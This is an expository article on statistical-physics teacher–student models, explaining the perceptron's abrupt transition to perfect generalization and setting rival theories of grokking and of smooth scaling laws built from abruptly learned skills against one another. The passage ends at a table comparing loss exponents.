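# Teacher–student models from statistical physics and what they explain about abrupt learning

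## The teacher–student setting and the perceptron that suddenly generalizes perfectly

A teacher–student model is a mathematical model in which one network, the student, learns from examples labeled by another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are fixed, and the inputs are random. The student receives the inputs and labels, but not the teacher's weights, and has to recover the teacher's rule. Because that rule is known exactly, one can calculate how often the student will err on new inputs, at least when the networks are very large. Physicists began doing these calculations in the late 1980s with methods from the theory of disordered magnets. They found that in some models the error drops suddenly from a large value to zero at a critical number of examples, instead of shrinking gradually as examples accumulate.

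The result has gained new interest because trained networks sometimes improve abruptly too. Some small networks generalize only long after they have fitted their training examples, which researchers call grokking, and some abilities of large language models seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. The jump proved for the perceptron, the simplest neural network, shows exactly what a jump in learning can consist of, but a result in a solvable model does not by itself explain either observation.

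### One perceptron learning from another

That network, the perceptron, multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the field's 2001 textbook, *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck call it the "hydrogen atom" of the subject. In their opening example, the 20 inputs are the digits of two ten-digit binary numbers, and the output should tell which number is larger. Powers of two work as weights if they are positive for one number and negative for the other. An untrained student is wrong half the time, but after training on a few hundred random examples, out of about a million possible inputs, it is rarely wrong.

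In the general setting, the teacher has a weight vector w* and the student has a weight vector w, both with N components and length √N. The components of the inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The overlap R = w·w*/N measures how well the two vectors agree. It is 0 when the student has learned nothing and 1 when its weights equal the teacher's.

The overlap alone fixes the generalization error, the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new input. Only the part of the input that lies in the plane of the two weight vectors matters, and in that plane the input points in a random direction. Each network splits the plane along a line perpendicular to its own weight vector. The two lines cross at the angle θ between the weight vectors, so the networks disagree inside two opposite wedges of angle θ. These take up 2θ of the full 2π, and since cos θ = R,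 the generalization error is

ε(R) = arccos(R)/π.

Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, derives the same formula from the central limit theorem, which implies that for large N the two weighted sums follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation R. An overlap of 0 gives an error of 50%, and an overlap of 0.9 still gives an error of 14%.

R is an order parameter, a number that summarizes the state of a system with very many parts. The other central quantity is the load α, the number of training examples divided by N. The theory takes the number of examples and N to infinity with α fixed. Random fluctuations then average out, so R has a definite value for each α.

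### Typical data and worst-case guarantees

A student's success depends on which examples it happens to receive. Physicists average over random examples partly because, as Engel and Van den Broeck note, experimenters often cannot choose their training data. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) also gives a mathematical reason. In a large system, some quantities take nearly the same value for almost every data set, so their average describes the typical case. The logarithm of the number of weight vectors that fit the examples usually behaves this way, but the number itself does not, because a few rare data sets with enormous numbers of fitting vectors can dominate its average. Averaging a logarithm is hard, and physicists do it with the replica method, which has no general proof but an excellent record.

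Computer scientists had instead sought a guarantee that holds for every input distribution and every target rule. Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory supplies one, in which the error falls roughly as the complexity of the class of rules divided by the number of examples. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, compare the two approaches on a perceptron with N weights, each +1 or −1. The general bound guarantees perfect learning after about N^(3/2) examples, but for spherically symmetric inputs a fixed multiple of N is enough. With 10,000 weights, the general bound requires about a million examples, while the typical-case result requires about 14,500. The general bound is correct but too loose to show the jump to perfect generalization. The typical-case result is sharper but holds only for the input distribution used in the calculation.

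### From Gardner's count to the 1992 paper

Elizabeth Gardner opened this line of work in 1987 and 1988 by asking how many of all possible weight vectors fit a given set of examples, rather than following a learning algorithm. Each example rules out the vectors that misclassify it, and the replica method gives the size of the remaining set. Her labels were random, so there was no rule to learn, and the question was how many labels a perceptron could store. According to the history in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026), a perceptron with N continuous weights can store about 2N random labels. For weights of ±1, Krauth and Mézard predicted a capacity of 0.833N in 1989, which mathematicians took more than three decades to prove.

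Gardner and Bernard Derrida then let a teacher produce the labels. The teacher's weight vector now fits any number of examples, so the question becomes how far from it the other weight vectors that fit them lie. Géza Györgyi and Naftali Tishby studied such a "reference perceptron" with noisy examples in *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989). In 1990 Györgyi predicted a sudden transition to perfect generalization for ±1 weights. The same year, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found the transition in noisy training in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, along with a state that generalizes poorly and persists beside the perfect one. Their long 1992 paper contains a version of the calculation that doesn't need replicas.

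### The calculation for weights of +1 and −1

If every weight in both networks is +1 or −1, there are 2^N possible students, one of which is identical to the teacher. Training is noisy and ends at a given student with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the number of training examples the student gets wrong and the temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T = 0, training always ends at one of the students with the fewest errors. At very high T, the examples have little effect unless there are very many of them.

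Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, use that last case, letting T and the number of examples grow together so that α/T stays finite. With so many examples, the fraction that a student gets wrong equals its generalization error, so E = αN·ε(R) and the difficult average over data sets is no longer needed.

Few errors speak for students near the teacher, but there are far more students at a distance. A student with overlap R agrees with the teacher on N(1+R)/2 of the weights. The number of ways to pick those weights is about exp(N·s(R)). If p = (1+R)/2 stands for the fraction of weights that agree, the entropy s(R) is

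s(R) = −p·ln p − (1−p)·ln(1−p).

Multiplying the number of students by the probability of each gives exp(−N·f(R)), with

f(R) = (α/T)·arccos(R)/π − s(R).

Physicists call f a free energy (here per weight and divided by T). Because N is in the exponent, nearly all the probability is concentrated where f is smallest.

At R = 1 there is only one student, and it makes no errors, so f = 0. A lower overlap dominates only if its f is negative, which requires α/T to be smaller than s(R)/ε(R). The last column of the table gives this limit.

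| Overlap R | Generalization error ε(R) | Entropy s(R) | s(R)/ε(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 0.2 | 0.436 | 0.673 | 1.544 |
| 0.4 | 0.369 | 0.611 | 1.655 |
| 0.6 | 0.295 | 0.500 | 1.695 |
| 0.8 | 0.205 | 0.325 | 1.587 |
| 0.9 | 0.144 | 0.199 | 1.383 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The ratio peaks at 1.696, near R = 0.58. Once α/T passes that value, the most probable overlap jumps directly from 0.58 to 1, and the generalization error drops straight from about 30% to zero. Biehl and Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, both cite the 1992 paper for this model and give the threshold as 1.69.

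This is a first-order transition: the order parameter jumps because a second, distinct state has become the most probable one. The old state does not vanish at that moment. Setting the slope of f to zero gives

α/T = π·√(1−R²)·artanh(R),

and the right-hand side never exceeds 2.08, which it reaches near R = 0.83. Up to that value f keeps a second minimum below R = 1, and Biehl and Kinzel give the same limit. Between 1.70 and 2.08 the poor state is therefore metastable. It is no longer the most probable state, but training can stay stuck in it, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point.

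At α/T = 1.8, the poor state has overlap R = 0.63 and free energy f = 0.031. Between there and R = 1, the free energy rises to a peak of 0.065 near R = 0.95. With 1,000 weights, the overlap at this peak is roughly 10^15 times less probable than the overlap of the poor state. A student that changes a few weights at a time will therefore practically never cross the barrier, even though the perfect state has lower free energy. Biehl reports that simulations of training show the matching hysteresis, in which the result depends on whether the load was rising or falling. The high-temperature limit is a drastic simplification, but *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1991) found the jump to perfect generalization at all temperatures. Its simulations matched the approximate theory quantitatively at high temperature and qualitatively at low temperature.

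### Without noise: enough data, no way to use it

At T = 0, the threshold is a single value of α, and counting the students that agree with the teacher on every example gives an upper bound on it. A student with error ε survives one random example, meaning it agrees with the teacher, with probability 1−ε, and survives αN examples with probability (1−ε)^(αN). Multiplying this probability by the number of students at each overlap with the teacher gives the expected number of survivors. Excluding the teacher, that number goes to zero once α exceeds 1.448. Haussler and colleagues use this argument to derive a rigorous bound on the whole learning curve, and they trace the value 1.448 to Gardner and Derrida.

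The true threshold is lower, because those rare data sets inflate the expected number of survivors. The replica method gives α ≈ 1.245, and Haussler and colleagues cite complete enumerations with up to 32 weights that agree. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula behind this prediction in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, so the jump is rigorously established for this model. They give the threshold as 1.249.

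Above the threshold, the teacher is typically the only student that fits the examples, but trying all 2^N candidates to find it is infeasible. Barbier and colleagues examined approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly refines an estimate of every weight. In large systems, the overlap between this estimate and the teacher follows an exact equation. The algorithm reaches the teacher only above α ≈ 1.493. Between the threshold and this value, the equation still has a stable solution at a lower overlap, and the algorithm stops there, so the metastable state becomes a computational obstacle. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that does better in this "hard phase" and conjectured that none exists. In *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*, Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022) consider this possibly one of the earliest known gaps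 between what data determine and what algorithms can extract from them. They found a similar first-order transition with three classes instead of two.

Algorithms also fail just below the threshold. Scardecchia lists four that find a student without training errors, but only outside a window from about α = 1.0 to 1.5. The usual explanation is that students that fit the data are isolated from one another. Flipping one weight of a teacher with 10,000 weights gives a student that errs on about 0.6% of inputs, or about 64 of 10,000 training examples. The chance that it gets none wrong is around e^−64, and there are only 10,000 such students, so the teacher almost certainly has no fitting student nearby. Replica calculations indicate that the typical fitting student is just as isolated. Gong and Li have proved this for random labels, at every load where solutions exist.

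According to Scardecchia, algorithms that succeed at low loads do so by landing in rare, dense clusters of students that fit the examples, which the typical-case count misses. These clusters shrink as α grows, and the theory suggests that they begin to break up near α = 1.1 and are gone at 1.245. A search inside the window therefore has to find an isolated point, while well above the window there are enough examples to guide the search.

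The claim that every efficient algorithm must fail in the hard phase remains a conjecture. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) does note that a large class of efficient algorithms provably fails when there is a gap in the possible distances between solutions. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) gives a negative result for algorithms that commit to choices as the data arrive, again with random labels.

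### What the jump depends on

Continuous weights remove the jump. If the student's weights may take any real values, with only the length of the vector fixed, the entropy becomes ½·ln(1−R²), up to a constant. It falls to minus infinity as R approaches 1, so an exact copy of the teacher is infinitely unlikely at any finite load. Minimizing f now gives

R = (α/T)/√((α/T)² + π²),

which rises smoothly. For large loads the error is close to T/α: 9.7% at α/T = 10 and 1.0% at α/T = 100. Biehl notes that the full replica treatment keeps the 1/α decline and changes the prefactor. Barbier and colleagues likewise found no transition when some of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest Gaussian, and there message passing attains the best possible error at every load.

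Discrete weights are not sufficient for a jump to perfect generalization either. In 1991 Seung and colleagues also studied a perceptron with discrete weights whose output is the weighted sum itself rather than its sign. It has a first-order transition only at low temperature. The transition leads to good but imperfect generalization, and the error then decays exponentially.

What separates these cases is how quickly the number of students grows as one moves away from zero error. With ±1 weights and a sign output, the error rises like the square root of the fraction of wrong weights. That is so steep that the extra students close to the teacher cannot compensate, and R = 1 is always at least a local minimum. With a linear output the error rises only in proportion to that fraction, the entropy wins very close to the teacher, and a small error remains at any finite load. With continuous weights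 the entropy wins by more, and the decline slows to a power law. The classification of learning curves that Seung and colleagues proposed in 1992 covers such asymptotic forms for rules the student can represent. For smooth networks, with continuous weights and smooth outputs, they derived an inverse power law. Discontinuous transitions to perfect generalization need some lack of smoothness. (Networks with hidden layers can also jump through specialization, when individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons.)

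The shape of the learning curve can even depend on the choice of teacher. Haussler and colleagues consider rules that require some subset of N true-or-false inputs to be true. When the correct rule is "always true", the error of the worst rule that fits the data drops abruptly at about log₂N examples, but when it is "always false", their bound declines gradually, even though the students and inputs are the same. For the ±1 perceptron, by contrast, every teacher gives the same curve.

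All of this assumes that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feedforward Neural Networks* describes a simple case where this assumption fails. The teacher receives more inputs than the student, so part of every label acts as noise for the student, which therefore cannot reach zero error, abruptly or otherwise. In 1992 Seung and colleagues found that the theory is also less dependable for such rules. The high-temperature limit and the annealed approximation, which averages the number of fitting students instead of its logarithm, predict the learning curves very well when the student can represent the rule, but in general give the wrong shape when it cannot. The generalization error also need not increase with temperature, so noise in training can help. The student can also enter a spin-glass phase, where high barriers separate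 many equally good states and the outcome depends on which one training reaches.

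## Grokking in solvable networks: phase transition or slow decay

The perceptron generalizes suddenly as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking a network generalizes late in training on a fixed set of examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described and named the effect in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks had to fill in missing entries in the table of an arithmetic operation, with every number presented as an arbitrary symbol. For division modulo 97, a network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalizing before step 100,000 and needed almost a million steps to get the other half right as well.

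Any explanation has to account for three details of these experiments. The delay grew steeply as the data shrank. For one operation, near the smallest workable data set, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights toward zero, helped generalization more than any other change to the training method, but the million-step run used none. In that run, the test loss (the quantity that training minimizes, computed on new inputs) rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

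### A transition among hidden neurons

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, trace the abruptness to a first-order transition like the perceptron's, but one that takes place neuron by neuron. Their teacher has a single weight vector w* of length 1. For a Gaussian input x, with z = w*·x, it outputs

z − 0.3·(z³ − 3z).

Subtracting 3z makes the cubic part uncorrelated with the linear part, so a student can learn one without the other. The student has K hidden neurons, each with its own weight vector w, and sums their outputs. Noisy training with weight decay continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The noise variance acts as the temperature T.

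In a wide network each neuron contributes little to the output. The neurons then become statistically independent, except that they all depend on what the network as a whole still gets wrong. Before the transition, this remaining error has the form b·z + c·(z³ − 3z), where b and c are the unlearned amounts of the two parts. It varies only along w*, so the one property of a neuron that matters is Φ = w·w*, its overlap with the teacher (not normalized here). With N inputs, the probability of an overlap is proportional to exp(−N·S(Φ)). For the weight scale in the experiment, the formula of Rubin and colleagues simplifies to

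S(Φ) = Φ² − (u/π)·q·(b − c·q)², with q = Φ²/(1 + Φ²).

The first term penalizes large weights and, like the entropy in the perceptron, favors low overlap. The second term rewards reducing the remaining error. Its strength u equals n²s²/(T²NK), where n is the number of examples and s² sets the size of the output weights, so u grows with more data or less noise.

At small Φ, the gain comes almost entirely from the linear part. At larger Φ, the cubic part also contributes. While the student has not learned that part, c is about −0.3, so the term −c·q adds to b and S can dip again far from zero. At low u, the only minimum is at Φ = 0, where neurons are not aligned with the teacher's direction. When u reaches about 30.2, two new minima become as deep as the one at zero. Rubin and colleagues place them at roughly Φ = +1 and Φ = −1.

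In the perceptron, the whole student would now jump. Here the neurons affect one another through the remaining error. Once some of them settle in the new minima, the network begins to learn the cubic part, which reduces the remaining error and, with it, the gain for the other neurons. Old and new minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of u. Rubin and colleagues call this the mixed phase and compare it to vapor condensing in a closed container, where droplets and vapor coexist because each new droplet lowers the pressure. With more data, more neurons align with the teacher, until all of them do. The network's error starts to fall abruptly at the transition, but it does not jump.

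To test this, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks, using 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples at the base size. With these values and the output weights they chose, u reaches 30.2 at T = 0.18. The networks began to learn the cubic part near that noise level, and the change was sharper in larger experiments. The distribution of overlaps across neurons also approached the predicted curve as the networks grew. In the infinitely wide limit where hidden neurons do not adapt to the task, learning the cubic part would take around 500,000 examples instead of 3,000.

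Rubin and colleagues solved the corresponding equations for addition modulo the prime 401, using a network with 1,000 neurons. The weights separate into independent frequencies, and the strength of a frequency plays the role of the overlap. As the noise falls, the mixed phase begins at T ≈ 0.227 and ends at T ≈ 0.175, and the remaining error shrinks by 30% across it. These results come from a calculation, not a training experiment, and the weight penalty was chosen to keep the calculation tractable. The predicted weights do, though, match the cosine waves in Andrey Gromov's earlier work on the same kind of network.

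The theory explains an abrupt change in what the neurons represent, but it leaves out the delay, the most striking part of grokking. It describes the network at equilibrium after training, as a function of data, noise or width rather than time. It also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the same changes in the neurons occur in finite data sets, where the difference exists.

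Metastability could produce a delay, since a network stuck in the old minimum would have to wait for noise to carry it out. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) demonstrates such a delay in a three-layer linear network. From a random start, the network learned both features of its task in about 10 passes through the data. When it started in a metastable state, prepared by training with stronger weight decay, it stayed there for about 5,500 passes and then escaped abruptly. The waiting time depended exponentially on the inverse of the learning rate, as expected for noise-driven escape over a barrier. But the network got stuck only because it was deliberately started in that state, and its training error never reached zero, so the experiment does not show that ordinary grokking networks get trapped this way. *Phase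 Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari, 2026) studies gradient descent itself in two-layer networks. In its account, the gradient becomes small after a first phase of training, and further progress depends on directions in which the loss curves downward. This curvature changes when the number of examples per input crosses a threshold.

### Slow decay and an accuracy threshold

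Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a grokking delay without a phase transition. Their teacher and student each output a weighted sum of the inputs, and the student minimizes its squared error by gradient descent with learning rate η. Because the training set is finite, its inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If ν is their variance in one direction, the difference between student and teacher weights in that direction shrinks as exp(−2ηνt). New inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Each direction's contribution to the test loss is therefore proportional to exp(−4ηνt), and its contribution to the training loss is ν times as large.

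Two directions are enough to see the effect. Suppose that ν is 1 in one and 0.01 in the other, and that the initial differences are equal. With time measured as τ = 4ηt,

training loss = 0.5·exp(−τ) + 0.005·exp(−0.01τ),

test loss = 0.5·exp(−τ) + 0.5·exp(−0.01τ).

Levi and colleagues define accuracy as the fraction of outputs whose squared error is below a fixed threshold, a rule they take from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). Under this rule, accuracy passes 95% when the loss falls to a quarter of the threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.001.

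| Time τ | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 1.0 | 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.45 | 36% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 54% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 95% | 16% |
| 500 | 0.000034 | 0.0034 | 100% | 41% |
| 760 | 0.0000025 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

The test loss falls more slowly than the training loss only at the start. From about τ = 10 both losses decay at the same rate, but the test loss is 100 times larger, so it needs another ln(100)/0.01 = 460 units of time to reach the same level. At τ = 760 the test loss crosses the accuracy threshold while still falling smoothly, with no abrupt change in the student. A smaller ν makes the delay much longer. With ν = 0.0001 in the slow direction, training accuracy reaches 95% at τ ≈ 8 and test accuracy at τ ≈ 76,000. Test accuracy climbs from 16% to 95% between τ = 30,000 and τ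 = 76,000, which looks abrupt on the logarithmic time axis that researchers usually choose for grokking.

With many inputs, ν takes a range of values, and the smallest is (1 − 1/√α)² for loads α above 1. For 1,000 inputs and 1,111 examples it is 0.0026, so the test loss ends up 380 times larger than the training loss. The delay grows without limit as α approaches 1. Below α = 1, the training inputs do not vary in some directions, and a fraction 1 − α of the initial test loss never disappears. Simulations matched these formulas without fitted parameters, and a two-layer network with a nonlinear hidden layer of 200 neurons followed them approximately. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of how one defines accuracy and involves no step from memorizing to understanding.

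The model has two weaknesses as an account of the original experiment. First, its test loss can only fall, whereas the transformer's kept rising until about step 100,000, long after the transformer had fitted the training data. Second, the transformer had about 400,000 parameters and fewer than 5,000 training examples, a load of about 0.01. A linear student at that load, also trained without weight decay, would keep 99% of its initial test loss and so barely generalize.

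*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, a student with more weights than training examples fits the training data early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and eventually generalizes well. Gradient descent quickly corrects the weights in the directions that the training data span. In all other directions, only weight decay shrinks the random initial weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηγ at each step, where η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the weight decay. The time to generalize therefore grows as 1/γ, while the paper's bound on the time to fit the data does not depend on γ. In its standard setting of 100 examples, 1,000 weights and γ = 0.0001, the test loss provably stays above 0.01 for about 12,000 steps. Levi and colleagues had already included weight decay, although Xu and colleagues state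 that they left it out. The new paper adds rigor and covers more general data and any surplus of weights over examples.

The proof holds even when the teacher always outputs zero. The student then has no rule to learn and only has to lose its initial weights, yet its loss curves still show grokking. A long delay is therefore not evidence that a network has learned structure in its task. But the proof requires weight decay, so it cannot explain the million-step run either.

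*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, by Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), describes a case where the two kinds of explanation nearly coincide. In its simplest model, the inputs are numbers, with positive examples above a gap around zero and negative examples below it, and the student learns only where to put the dividing line. Gradient descent moves the line toward the average of the training inputs. Training error vanishes once the line passes the last misclassified training example, and test error vanishes later, when the line enters the gap. Shortly before it vanishes, the test error is proportional to the time remaining. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition, meaning that the slope of the error changes abruptly but the error itself does not jump. But the student's only parameter moves smoothly, and the error reaches zero at a definite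 time because the gap contains no inputs. If the average lies outside the gap, the test error never vanishes. Žunkovič and Ilievski relate the model to teachers whose labels depend only on a few neighboring inputs, such as the cellular automaton rule 30, and attribute grokking to this locality.

### Changing the size of the problem

A steep curve at one system size cannot distinguish a phase transition from a fast but smooth change. In a finite system the order parameter always changes smoothly, even where it would jump in an infinite system. Telling the two apart requires comparing curves across system sizes, which physicists call finite-size scaling. At a phase transition, the curve keeps getting steeper as the system grows, around a point that stays in place, while in a smooth crossover the steepening stops. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,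 calls for the same evidence before describing grokking as a phase transition, preferably using an order parameter other than the accuracy being explained.

In March 2026, Bi, Zhang and colleagues carried out such a test in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, using small transformers that learn addition modulo a prime p. They took p as the size and kept the network the same, since changing its width would have meant comparing different models. For each p, they varied the fraction of the p² possible sums used for training. Their order parameter is computed from the network's internal representation of held-out sums late in training. It is the logarithm of the variance in the five leading directions divided by the variance in all the others. The main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A follow-up covered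 six primes up to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46.

The change in the order parameter became steeper as p grew. Bi and colleagues computed a ratio of moments, the Binder cumulant, from the 50 runs at each setting. At a phase transition this ratio does not depend on size, so the curves for different sizes should cross at one point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.42 in the follow-up, where the crossings were closer together.

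The last test measured how much the order parameter varied between seeds. This variation peaks near the transition, and the peak should keep growing as a power of p if there is a phase transition but level off if there is a smooth crossover. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for comparing fitted curves, favored the power law by 11.4 in the main sweep and 16.8 in the follow-up. With one peak per prime, a difference of 16.8 means that the leveling-off curve had about 16 times the squared error of the power law. This support is strong but comes from few points, because the follow-up has only six primes, four of them from the main sweep. Bi and colleagues also tried only one formula for a crossover.

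The results do not establish whether the transition is first-order. The Binder cumulant became negative at the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition, but the distribution of the order parameter across seeds had only one peak, and two coexisting states should produce two.

These results support Rubin and colleagues' claim that a network's internal representation reorganizes at a critical amount of data, but they do not show whether it does so through a mixed phase. The single peak is compatible with a mixed phase, because that phase combines two kinds of neurons within each network, and every run could contain them in similar proportions.

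The results also limit the argument of Levi and colleagues. The order parameter of Bi and colleagues involves no accuracy threshold, so a threshold cannot have produced the sharpening they measured. A critical amount of data alone would not rule out a linear explanation, since a linear student's final test loss also reaches zero at a definite load, α = 1. But a linear student has no hidden representation to reorganize. The cause of the delay remains open, because Bi and colleagues compared networks late in training. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) follows networks of several widths through training. The exponent that describes how gradient bursts grow with network size rose gradually from 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 after it.

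### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

A rival explanation is that the delay comes from slow movement without any barrier. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, estimated how much of a one-layer transformer's parameter space belongs to each combination of training loss and test accuracy, for arithmetic modulo 67. At low training loss, generalizing states took up far more space than memorizing ones, and no barrier appeared between them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorization is not a metastable state and compare it to a glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to find their places and then relaxes very slowly. They also designed an optimizer to explore parameter space more widely, and it learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) adopts this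 explanation.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results overturn Rubin and colleagues' claim of a first-order transition, though they add that the two groups studied different networks and data. They looked for a barrier only along test accuracy and at a single value of p, so they could have missed a barrier along another quantity, such as the overlap of individual neurons with the teacher. Bi and colleagues consider a finite-size transition a more natural explanation of their own data than a general slowdown. A transition and a slowdown can also occur together. A liquid, for example, has a definite freezing point but can still turn into a glass if it cools too fast.

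## Smooth scaling laws from many abruptly learned skills

Grokking experiments follow one task at a time. A language model learns many skills at once, and its progress can look smooth or abrupt depending on the measure. Its average loss on new text falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation used in training, a regularity called a scaling law. Scores on single tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic can stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Machine learning researchers usually call this sudden appearance of an ability emergence. Physicists use the word more broadly. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the parts of a system lack, and notes that nobody has established whether discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for it.

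A network's total loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns each skill abruptly, as long as the loss is a sum over many skills learned at different times.

### Adding up the missing skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that prediction relies on a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns common skills before rare ones. The k-th most common skill has frequency

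p_k = k^−(a+1)/ζ(a+1),

where a is the skill exponent and ζ(a+1), the sum of k^−(a+1) over all k, makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose that every example calls for exactly one skill and that lacking it always costs the same. After the first n skills, the excess loss (the part that further learning could remove) is then proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^−a/(a·ζ(a+1)).

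With a = 0.6, the most common skill covers 44% of examples. A network with the first 10 skills lacks the skill needed for 18% of examples, a network with 100 skills for 4.6%, and a network with 1,000 skills for 1.2%. The jumps soon become too small to show in the total loss. Learning the hundredth skill removes only 0.6% of the remaining excess loss.

The scaling laws also depend on how many skills a network can learn with a given amount of a resource. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the excess loss falls with exponent a. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn then has a frequency inversely proportional to the size of the training set, so n grows as that size to the power 1/(a+1), and the loss exponent is a/(a+1). Training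 time has the same exponent if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Marcus Hutter had derived a similar law for data in 2021, for a learner that acquires each feature the first time it sees it.

Michaud and colleagues then built a task with the assumed structure, called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The active control bit selects one of 500 skills, each of which is to tell whether three particular task bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The skills' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4, and networks with one hidden layer had to discover the relevant bits from examples. As training time, training data or network width increased, the loss on each skill stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, with the most frequent skills first. The average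 loss over all skills fell approximately as a power law, with more noise for width than for data. The mechanism therefore works in a trained network, provided the data have this structure.

### Looking for skills in language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same structure in Pythia, a suite of language models of different sizes trained on the same collection of text. They ran seven models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the parameters that encode the vocabulary), on about 10 million tokens, the words and word pieces that the models predict. For the six smallest models, the mean loss fell as a power of model size with exponent 0.083, so halving the loss takes more than 4,000 times as many parameters. The largest model did not fit this trend, and they left it out.

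The hypothesis was designed to explain the power law in the mean loss, so the losses on individual tokens are a better test of it. If each token depended on a single skill, its loss should be either high or low, and the distribution of losses should have two peaks, but the measured distribution did not. Losses near zero were the most common and became more so in larger models, but most of the mean came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

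Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens depends on several skills, much as many genes contribute to one trait. This would reconcile the hypothesis of abruptly learned skills with smooth curves, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run for each model size.

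Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which gives the change to the weights that would improve the prediction, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing sequences of numbers. If a is 0.083, a group's size should fall with its rank to the power −1.083. They measured a power of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This agrees with the prediction, but it would agree about as well with any a between 0.04 and 0.44.

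### A solvable model of the jumps

In the skills hypothesis, the jumps are an assumption. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive them from gradient descent on the parity task. Their model, which is not a teacher–student network, contains the correct parity functions from the start and only has to learn how strongly to use each one.

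The strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, much as a signal in a two-layer network passes through two weights. The gradient of each parameter is proportional to the other, so a weak skill grows slowly, and growth speeds up until little error remains. Let r be the strength of the k-th skill as a fraction of its final value. With unlimited data,

dr/dt = 2ηS·p_k·r·(1 − r),

where η is the learning rate and S is the size of the correct outputs. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts from the initial strength r₀:

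r(t) = 1/(1 + (1/r₀ − 1)·exp(−2ηS·p_k·t)).

Time appears only in the product p_k·t, so all skills follow the same curve at different speeds. The k-th skill takes k^(a+1) times as long to learn as the first. For a = 0.6, the second skill takes 3 times as long and the fifth 13 times as long.

Nam and colleagues use these curves to rigorously derive the exponents that Michaud and colleagues had argued for informally. They also add an exponent for compute, the product of model size and training time. For a given amount of compute, it is best to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model has room for. A model with room for n skills then needs training time proportional to n^(a+1) and compute proportional to n^(a+2). Each row of the table assumes that only the resource it names is scarce.

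| Scarce resource | Loss exponent | Exponent for a = 0.6 | Loss left after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | a | 0.6 | 25% |
| Training time or data | a/(a+1) | 0.375 | 42% |
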